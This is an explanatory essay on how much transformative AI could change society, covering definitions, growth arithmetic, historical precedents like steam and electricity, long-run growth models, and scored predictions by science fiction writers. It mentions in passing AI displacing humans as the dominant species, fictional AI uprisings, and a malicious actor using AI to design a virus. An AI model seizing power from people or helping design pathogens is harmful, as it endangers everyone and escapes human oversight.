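# How much transformative AI could change society, and how to plan for it

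## What transformative AI means and how the size of a social change is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, the shift to machine production and lasting economic growth that began in Britain in the 18th century. Economists, forecasters, philosophers and AI researchers have long debated how much AI will change society. Some expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, while others expect a change with no precedent since humans came to dominate the planet. Families, companies and governments have to make decisions without knowing which view is right.

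### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explained the priorities of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (2025). The definition covers AI that brings on "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy reported in a later note that most people who encountered this definition misread it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect a far smaller change. On the note's six measures of human well-being and empowerment, the industrial revolution was a much larger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

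*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into three levels. All three require change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies, since an attempt to get rid of it now would very likely kill a great many people. The levels differ in how broad the change is (how many parts of life it touches) and how extreme it is (how far it moves them). AI that irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, is *narrowly transformative*. AI that changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, is *transformative*. *Radically transformative* AI does this too, and its effects are extreme enough to cause radical shifts in the measures of human progress or to reverse trends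 thought permanent. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only past changes that reach this level.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for a smaller change than Open Philanthropy does. Open Philanthropy's meaning matches what they call "radically transformative AI", so a person who predicts that AI will be "transformative" may mean either size of change.

If transformative AI is defined by its effects, nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until those effects have occurred. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used a threshold that is easier to check: AI that replaces humans in 50 percent or more of economically useful work. But this threshold covers a somewhat different set of cases. An economy could automate half of its present tasks and give people new ones. And some changes as large as a revolution would need very little automation.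 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives the example of a malicious actor who uses AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society, from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which are defined by what a system can do. AGI can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Researchers who need a testable definition of AGI use very different thresholds. Google DeepMind's researchers, as Convergence Analysis reports, grade AGI by level and think that rapid social change may begin at the "competent" level, which means better than at least half of skilled adults. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026),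 the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records, sets a higher threshold. It requires an AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

How much an AI system changes society depends on more than its capability. A narrow system that made energy almost free could transform society without being an AGI, while an AGI might change little for a long time if it was expensive to run or if law and custom kept it out of most workplaces.

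AI had become much more capable by December 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete with 80 percent success, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, the record was an hour and a half, and the typical expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. By December the strongest models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own. AI improved just as quickly at mathematics. In 2025 it could beat elite humans in competitions, and by late 2026 it was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

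### When, how much, how fast, and whether it is good

Arguments about whether AI is a big deal often mix together at least four questions: when AI of a given level arrives, how much it changes society, how fast the change happens once it starts, and whether the result is good.

The statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver separates the timing of AI's effects from their size. In *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, a ChinaTalk interview, he gave a rough 25 percent chance that AI will have an overwhelming effect soon and another 25 percent that the same effect will come one to three decades later. He gave the remaining 50 percent to AI being more important than the internet or the automobile but leaving human dynamics fundamentally as they are. If the near date passes without an overwhelming effect, the chance of one falls from one in two to one in three on Silver's numbers. That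 drop is meaningful but far from a refutation, and people who treat a missed date as proof that AI is overrated are confusing when the effect comes with how large it is.

Convergence Analysis points out that transformative AI would transform society only some time after it is built, because organisations first have to deploy it and change how they work. Open Philanthropy adds a date in between, when the eventual impact becomes all but guaranteed. It suggests that the industrial revolution may have reached this point by 1810, although most of its impact was still to come. This middle date matters most for anyone hoping to steer the outcome, but it is also the hardest to recognise at the time.

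The speed of a social change matters separately from its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Societies have absorbed a century of progress before, with some terrible episodes, but they had a hundred years to do it. If research sped up twentyfold, legislatures and courts would not speed up to match.

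The definition of transformative AI covers both good and bad changes. An end to poverty would qualify, and so would an unshakeable dictatorship. Confusing the size of the change with whether it is good does a lot of damage to the debate. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* that most of the serious arguments that AI will turn out fine are really arguments that its effects will stay small. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the internet, and who would be frightened of anything much bigger, disagrees with the pessimists about size but may agree with them about what a bigger change would bring.

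### Measures of size and what they miss

The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Its great advantage is that figures exist for most countries, and estimates go back many centuries. But GDP leaves out unpaid work and most of the value of free goods, and it doesn't show who gets what. It is also a poor measure of changes like the one nuclear weapons made, which altered the terms of conflict between great powers but had little effect on output. In the extreme case, GDP could soar in an economy of machines that produce for other machines, even if people were no better off or no longer existed.

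Labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, helps show how income is divided, but it can mislead badly on its own. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If output rises tenfold while labour share falls to 20 percent, workers receive 200 units and owners receive 800. Workers now have more than three times as much as before, but their total income has dropped from one and a half times the owners' to a quarter of it. Whether that counts as progress depends a good deal on how the owners use their income.

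Measures of health and freedom, such as life expectancy or political rights, come closer to what people care about, but many of them have an upper limit. Literacy cannot exceed 100 percent, and a country where nearly every child already survives cannot cut child deaths by much more. An enormous change could barely move such a measure if earlier changes had already brought it near its limit.

Power is the hardest to measure. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot one proxy, war-making capacity, alongside GDP over some four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upward with the industrial revolution. But war-making capacity doesn't measure control. They also raise the possibility that AI surveillance could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent. That would be a momentous change in who holds power, but it might not show up in a chart of military capacity or output.

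Silver's answer to this mess is a single score. His Technological Richter Scale, from the book *On the Edge*, borrows two features from the scale for earthquakes: each step up stands for ten times the force, and inventions become rarer as the level rises. Levels 1 to 5 run from a half-formed idea to a product that leads its category. The upper half looks like this:

| Level | Rough meaning | Examples |
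|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes; the VCR near the top of the level |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them |

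Silver's own examples don't include the industrial revolution, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also uses the scale. Its 2025 wording places the industrial revolution at level 9, alongside the printing press, as a "technology of the millennium" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Transformative AI therefore begins at about level 9. Level 10 represents a different order of change, and only one earlier case has reached it.

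Every placement on this scale is a judgment, because nobody has an instrument to measure social change as seismologists measure an earthquake's energy. Some of Silver's placements look doubtful. He puts blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, but when thezvi polled readers on blockchain against various level-6 inventions, blockchain lost heavily. The ratings also mix possible and actual effects, since nuclear weapons get their 9 largely for what they could do, while fire and the wheel get theirs for what they did. The scale doesn't measure how fast a change happens or whether it is good or bad. Silver expects a level-10 technology to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and both outcomes get the same score. Still, the scale gives people who disagree about AI a common way to state how large a change they mean,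 which GDP alone does not.

### Growth arithmetic

Much of the argument about size is about growth rates, and small differences in a rate compound into large differences in output. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *n* years it is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which at low rates is close to 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent a year and in 15 years at 4.7 percent.

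| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

An economy growing 16.6 percent a year would be ten times its present size within 15 years and a hundred times within 30. At 2 percent, a tenfold increase takes about 116 years. Economists often define "explosive" growth as at least 30 percent a year. The rule of 70 becomes less accurate at these rates. At 30 percent, it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

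Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a scenario in which ten thousand robots land on Ceres, the largest asteroid, in 2055 and double their number every year. By 2065 there are about 10 million. The doubling time then drops to six months, which allows twenty doublings in the next decade, and by 2075 there are some ten trillion robots. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If each doubling took two years throughout, there would be only ten doublings in the twenty years, and Ceres would have 10 million robots in 2075, about a millionth as many.

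### Forecasts and scenarios

The Ceres story is a scenario. It describes what follows from stated assumptions without assigning a probability, and its author says that reality would be messier. Forecasts include probabilities, so one can check over many forecasts whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI, on average, a 24 percent chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11 percent chance of being at level 10.

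Both are useful, but readers go wrong when they mistake one for the other. A detailed scenario feels likely because it is easy to picture, yet each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. It is fair to challenge a scenario's assumptions, or the steps from them to the result, but not to object that its author cannot know the future, since the author never claimed to.

A conditional forecast falls between the two. It predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened, and people can easily drop that assumption when they repeat the forecast. The median expert in the same survey gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), not the 50 percent a headline might report. The figure is approximate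 because the two medians may come from different experts.

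## What past economic revolutions suggest

The definition of transformative AI uses the industrial revolution as its threshold. Many people also use history to estimate how large the effects of AI will be. They choose a reference class, meaning a group of past events that AI seems to resemble, measure how much those events changed the world, and apply the result to AI. The choice of class matters more than the later steps. People who group AI with the steam engine and the electric motor expect it to take decades to add a little to yearly growth, while those who group it with the start of farming and the start of industry expect growth to become many times faster.

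### How large the industrial revolution was

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses six measures of human well-being and power that go back to about 1000 BCE: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy captured per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. The trends in all six changed sharply shortly after 1800, far more than at any earlier time in recorded history.

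World life expectancy had probably stayed between 25 and 30 years for millennia, but by 2000 it was about 36 years higher. For comparison, Muehlhauser estimates that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy. GDP per person had stayed between roughly 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) since ancient times, then reached 300 dollars by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Even the Black Death, which by his estimate killed almost a tenth of the world's people, did not lastingly change the trend in any of the six measures.

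The long flat stretch before 1800 is partly an assumption. Muehlhauser had no real data on early life expectancy or extreme poverty, so he drew slowly changing lines that match what historians generally believe. His source on democracy starts in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. The figures for energy and war-making capacity come from a single historian, Ian Morris, and cover only the leading Western and Eastern civilisations of each period. Nobody has long-run data on happiness or the strength of social ties. Muehlhauser warns that the common view that the industrial revolution caused all these changes is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

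These gaps make the agreement between the six measures less impressive than it looks on a chart, but they hardly affect the size of the change. Even if people before 1800 had been twice as rich as the highest estimate, world income per person would still have risen about sixteenfold by 2000.

### Slow payoffs from steam and electricity

The industrial revolution looks much less dramatic over a few decades than over a few millennia. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimates how much steam added to British growth using growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. One source is extra equipment. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year, and income from steam engines was about 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution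 of 0.06 percentage points a year. The paper then adds the gain from steam power becoming cheaper, and repeats the calculation for railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam power was slow to matter because early engines were expensive to run and water power remained competitive. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. A Manchester textile mill paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in 1830, the same as in 1800. Better boilers then made high-pressure engines worth using in the mills, and by 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

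Crafts's method leaves out spillovers, such as the benefits of factories clustering in cities. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards, so counting them would make steam's estimated effect larger but no earlier. Steam never accounted for most of British growth in the 19th century. This is a problem for comparisons between AI and the industrial revolution, because they set one technology against the combined effect of many. AI may be more like the whole collection than like the steam engine, but that would have to be argued separately.

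Electricity was similarly slow to raise productivity in American factories. For about three decades, total factor productivity (TFP), the ratio of output to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, and that its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

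Old factories caused much of the delay. Those designed for steam or water power still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. Many owners just added electric motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could give each machine its own motor. They could then put the plant on one floor, arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them, and alter one department without stopping the others.

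David and Wright attribute the productivity surge only partly to the electric motor. Large regional utilities had made power cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed up industrial wages, which gave firms a reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. If the timing of the surge depended on cheap power and immigration law, we can't assume that another technology would take as long to raise productivity.

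### Wages during the industrial revolution

Workers may not benefit quickly from a large rise in output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, which is adjusted for the cost of living, rose only 12 percent. He estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half in the middle of the 19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent.

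In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital and therefore the rate of profit. Capitalists saved much of their profit and invested it in more machinery. Once investment had caught up with what the technology required, wages began to rise with output. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage rose 123 percent and output per worker rose 90 percent.

Newer data have undermined part of this account. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that labour share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produce, rather than the cost of living, and the price of British exports such as cotton cloth was falling fast. With this correction, labour share rises slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4 percent. The profit share still rose, but mainly at the expense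 of landowners. In Crafts's account, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did, at a little under 0.4 percent a year in the six decades after 1770.

Living standards rose little in either version. Crafts, who kept Allen's series for living standards, finds a gain of only 11.6 percent between 1770 and 1820, though other historians' series show considerably bigger gains by 1840. Crafts also notes that population was growing much faster than an earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling, so a small gain was a good result by the standards of the time. People who worry about AI often cite Engels' pause as a case of machines enriching owners at workers' expense. That is the most doubtful part of the account, and the claim that living standards took a long time to improve much is better supported.

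### Growth modes and accelerating growth

Steam and electricity each changed an economy that was already growing. Two economists have looked for a pattern in the growth of the world economy over thousands or even millions of years. The most extreme estimates drawn from history come from their results.

Robin Hanson describes the past as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but eventually becomes most of it because it grows faster than the rest. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted three modes to estimates of world output since 2 million BCE. For the period before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

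| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times faster |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |
| Next mode, by extrapolation | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 times faster |

To get the last row, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 gives a little over nine days, and dividing by 140 gives a little over sixteen. He called the result fantastic, but noted that a similar forecast before either of the earlier economic transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

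The extrapolation is much less solid than the narrow range suggests. It relies on only three jumps, and one of those starts from animal brains, which don't measure output. Hanson also tried a model that adds four modes together, and it fitted the data almost as well. In that model, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Doubling in four years would still be extraordinary, at about 19 percent growth a year, but it is far slower than doubling in two weeks.

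The 6.3-year doubling time for industry has not appeared either. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by saying the world was in the middle of a long, slow transition. Output then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced separate modes with one continuous process. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growth rate *g* depends on the size of the economy *y*:

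*g* = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate whatever its size. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The theory is that a larger economy can put more resources into new ideas, which everyone can then use. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only about 68 percent as long. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9. An endless series of such doublings would fit into about 63 years, at the end of which output would be infinite.

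History includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation and ran it thousands of times. He hoped this would make an explosion to infinity merely possible. Instead, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never happens. That last figure leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, so it shouldn't be taken as a real probability.

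Output can't become infinite, so in his plainer account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, a simulated economy grew rapidly and then crashed. An earlier curve of this kind is another reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to world population and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and the population growth rate has been falling since it peaked in 1968.

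### Problems with the long-run record

Hanson and Roodman both rely on figures that nobody measured at the time. For world output in 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies four million people by 400 dollars, the estimated cost of keeping one person alive for a year. His next figure is for 5000 BCE. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly population estimates converted to dollars. A curve that fits these estimates closely doesn't necessarily show that the growth rate depended on the size of the economy.

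Smooth acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a few separate jumps in the data, and Karnofsky leaves both possibilities open in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes). The difference matters a great deal for AI. If growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger, another acceleration is already on its way. If each acceleration needed its own breakthrough, such as farming or industry, the next one will need another breakthrough, which may not come.

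Roodman's own checks are evidence for jumps. He fitted the model to the data before a given year, then checked where the next observation fell in the range of predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, so the industrial revolution was too large and sudden to be a random fluctuation in his model. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the predicted range.

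I think the steadiness of recent growth is a bigger problem than the ancient data, though it gives reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction.

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, as Roodman notes. Electricity, the car and the computer all arrived during that time, and they seem to have kept growth at its old rate without raising it. On this record, a new technology of the same importance would keep growth at about 2 percent a year. But economists have no simple explanation of why growth has been so steady. American population growth is one of the more plausible sources of steady growth, yet it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while output per person kept rising at much the same pace.

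Open Philanthropy concludes from this, in a report on explosive growth, that even people who distrust every detailed model of the past should give at least some probability to growth speeding up again, because it has sped up greatly over the long run. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how high the probability should be, and neither curve gives a reliable number.

### AI as normal technology

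The slow payoffs from steam and electricity support a different view of AI, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades". His disagreement with people who expect an upheaval within a few years is therefore largely about speed.

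The argument depends on how long organisations take to deploy a capable system and change how they work, and a better model does not necessarily shorten that time. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the rapid spread of chatbots in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Millions of people can get access to a tool at once, but making it a real part of how they work takes far longer.

Access to AI has spread fast. ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to language models, came out in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. Chatbots reached people through phones and computers they already had, while electricity needed power stations, wires and new machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that a count of users includes someone who asks for a recipe once a week. Such a user has adopted AI without changing much about how they work, a little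 like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts.

AI companies are harder to fit into their account. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so the change there went well beyond access to the technology and took a few years rather than decades. But these companies can adopt AI unusually easily because their work is already digital, their staff know the technology better than anyone, and they have few old factories to protect. A hospital or a court has to deal with professional rules, legal liability and people who may not want the change. The labs' experience therefore shows that not every kind of work takes decades to change, but it is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. The long delay after steam and electricity arrived was in output per worker across the economy, which neither the number of AI users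 nor the share of code that AI writes measures.

The delays have also been getting shorter. Crafts estimated that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity and electricity about 40, and he thought that computers had affected productivity quite quickly by comparison. Three cases are too few for a reliable trend, but they give no reason to expect AI to take as long as electricity did.

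There is also a logical objection. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. An ordinary technology would start slowly, but so would one of Hanson's growth modes, because the new sector is at first too small to affect the total. Evidence of slow diffusion can therefore count against a sudden change this year, but it is little help in predicting how large the change will eventually be.

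### What carries over to AI

Applying each precedent to AI directly shows how much depends on the reference class.

| If AI resembles | What happened then | The same change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways, 1850–1870 | Added 0.38 points a year to the growth of British output per worker | About 8 percent more output per worker after 20 years |
| Computers and telecoms, 1974–1990 | Added 0.68 points a year to the growth of American output per worker | About 15 percent more after 20 years |
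| The industrial revolution as a whole | World GDP per person rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries | More than thirtyfold, over an unknown period |
| A new growth mode | Growth became 140 to 250 times faster | World output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

History rules out one common objection to the lower half of the table, that changes this large never happen. Anyone in 1800 who projected world income per person from the previous two thousand years would have expected almost no growth, and been too low by a factor of more than thirty. That rise shows such changes are possible, but not how often they happen or whether AI will cause one, so we can't use it to choose between the rows.

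The precedents are a much weaker guide to speed. The delays after steam and electricity depended on boilers, buildings, power prices and labour markets, and AI faces different obstacles. Even the industrial revolution took about a century to raise world income per person from $200 to $679. A change of the same size from AI could be gradual enough for societies to adapt, or far more abrupt.

Large economic changes don't always make people better off. In early industrial England, some workers' material living standards rose without a matching improvement in their health or working hours, according to an article from the London School of Economics (LSE 2022). The shift to farming may have been worse. Karnofsky guesses on Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, and that more people came to live under strict hierarchy and even slavery. By Hanson's figures, the same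 shift made the world economy grow about 250 times faster.

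## What science fiction and earlier predictions got right and wrong

Far more people get their picture of advanced AI from films and novels than from economic history. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tries to introduce the subject, more than half the time people first bring up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Such stories are poor evidence about the future, but some science-fiction writers and many other futurists also made factual predictions that can be checked.

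### Fiction as evidence

The fallacy Yudkowsky describes is drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented to suit a story. Robots rebel in many films, but that doesn't show how often real ones would. People seldom make this mistake openly. More often, they start from what a film showed and discuss only small adjustments to it. A story also has to follow one course of events, so even a careful author leaves out how likely the alternatives were. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a prediction because it sounds like a film.

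In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named a related error "good-story bias", the tendency to find an outcome more plausible because it would make a good story. People may underrate the chance of a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning because it would make a terrible film, with no hero and no struggle. The same bias probably leads people to underrate some good outcomes that would make dull films, such as falling electricity prices.

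Fiction also tends to change one thing and hold most of the world fixed. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI can build machines that pass for human and send them through time, yet a human resistance beats it. In *Her* (2013), the hero falls in love with an AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once, yet he earns his living writing other people's personal letters, a job the AI could obviously do. In Asimov's story "Robbie", a family of the late 1990s has a robot nursemaid, but the father still spends Sunday afternoon on the couch with a newspaper. These choices make sense in fiction, because readers need someone to identify with and a world they can follow, but they make for bad forecasts. An AI able to do one of these things would be changing medicine, war and office work in the same years, so fiction tends to understate how broad the change would be even when it exaggerates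 the drama.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to find what people hope for and fear from AI. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), sorts these hopes and fears into four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
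| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In their account, whether a hope or its paired fear comes true depends on control. Dihal argues that the hopes lead to the fears because people imagine humanlike machines, and a machine with the qualities needed to fulfil our hopes could also choose not to. This explains a good deal about the stories but is less convincing as a claim about real systems, since some of the hopes don't require anything humanlike. For example, a program that helps chemists find drugs could lengthen lives without having any wishes of its own.

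### Can anyone predict a world with greater minds?

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put it in the near future. Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence, which would then drive progress much faster than people could, partly by creating still more intelligent successors. He called this point the Singularity. Forecasts of human affairs rely on some understanding of the people who make the decisions, but after the Singularity, minds that no forecaster understands would make the most important decisions.

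A novelist can't portray a mind far more capable than ours by writing a character who thinks like a person, only faster. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If it wouldn't, a sped-up human is a poor model for a mind that differs from ours as much as ours differs from a dog's.

The usual reply is that people can predict some things about a mind without understanding it. A butterfly doesn't know why a child is chasing it, but its instinct to avoid large animals works on children too. Physics also sets limits that apply to any mind, however intelligent. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody will ever have an ordinary conversation between the two planets. Energy is also limited. Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use. If energy use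 grew 30 percent a year, it would reach that total in about 35 years, and growth at that rate would then have to stop or move off the planet.

Incentives also allow some prediction, and Vinge himself relied on them. He argued that laws against superhuman AI would fail because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever has it, so a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. He was predicting what people would do before the Singularity, while they still made the decisions. Using incentives to predict what happens afterwards requires assuming something about what the new minds want, or at least that several of them compete for the same resources.

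Vinge's argument that we can't predict what follows superhuman AI seems much stronger for some questions than for others. We can use physical limits to estimate how large an economy could become, but they are almost no help in predicting whether people would live well in it, so his argument is still strong on that question.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves four years for his forecast to come true. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the 20th century, but no one did.

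### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A fair test of past predictions needs forecasters who weren't chosen for having been right, because picking out famous hits or misses proves very little. Karnofsky therefore asked Arb Research, a forecasting group, to score the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction: Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

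Arb left out the stories and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the authors' non-fiction. The team found predictions with text searches and by hand, and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also graded difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. They usually gave undated predictions the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages below exclude ambiguous cases, and the column on economic and cultural effects is his totals minus his technology figures.

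| Author | All predictions | Technology alone | Effects on the economy or culture | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Science fiction writers made some impressive predictions, along with some wrong ones. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers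 to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel, but he contradicted himself on the common cold, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. This is only suggestive, because the samples are small and the two kinds of prediction may differ in difficulty. But how much AI will change society is the kind of question these writers usually got wrong.

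Karnofsky says the overall record looks "fine". Asimov got about half of his difficult predictions right, with little sign of systematic research. Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on the evidence and give probabilities. He argues that even a hit rate like Asimov's would be enough reason to take the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously. Gavin Leech (2022) reaches a similarly mild verdict in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, calling the three "not great" but not terrible.

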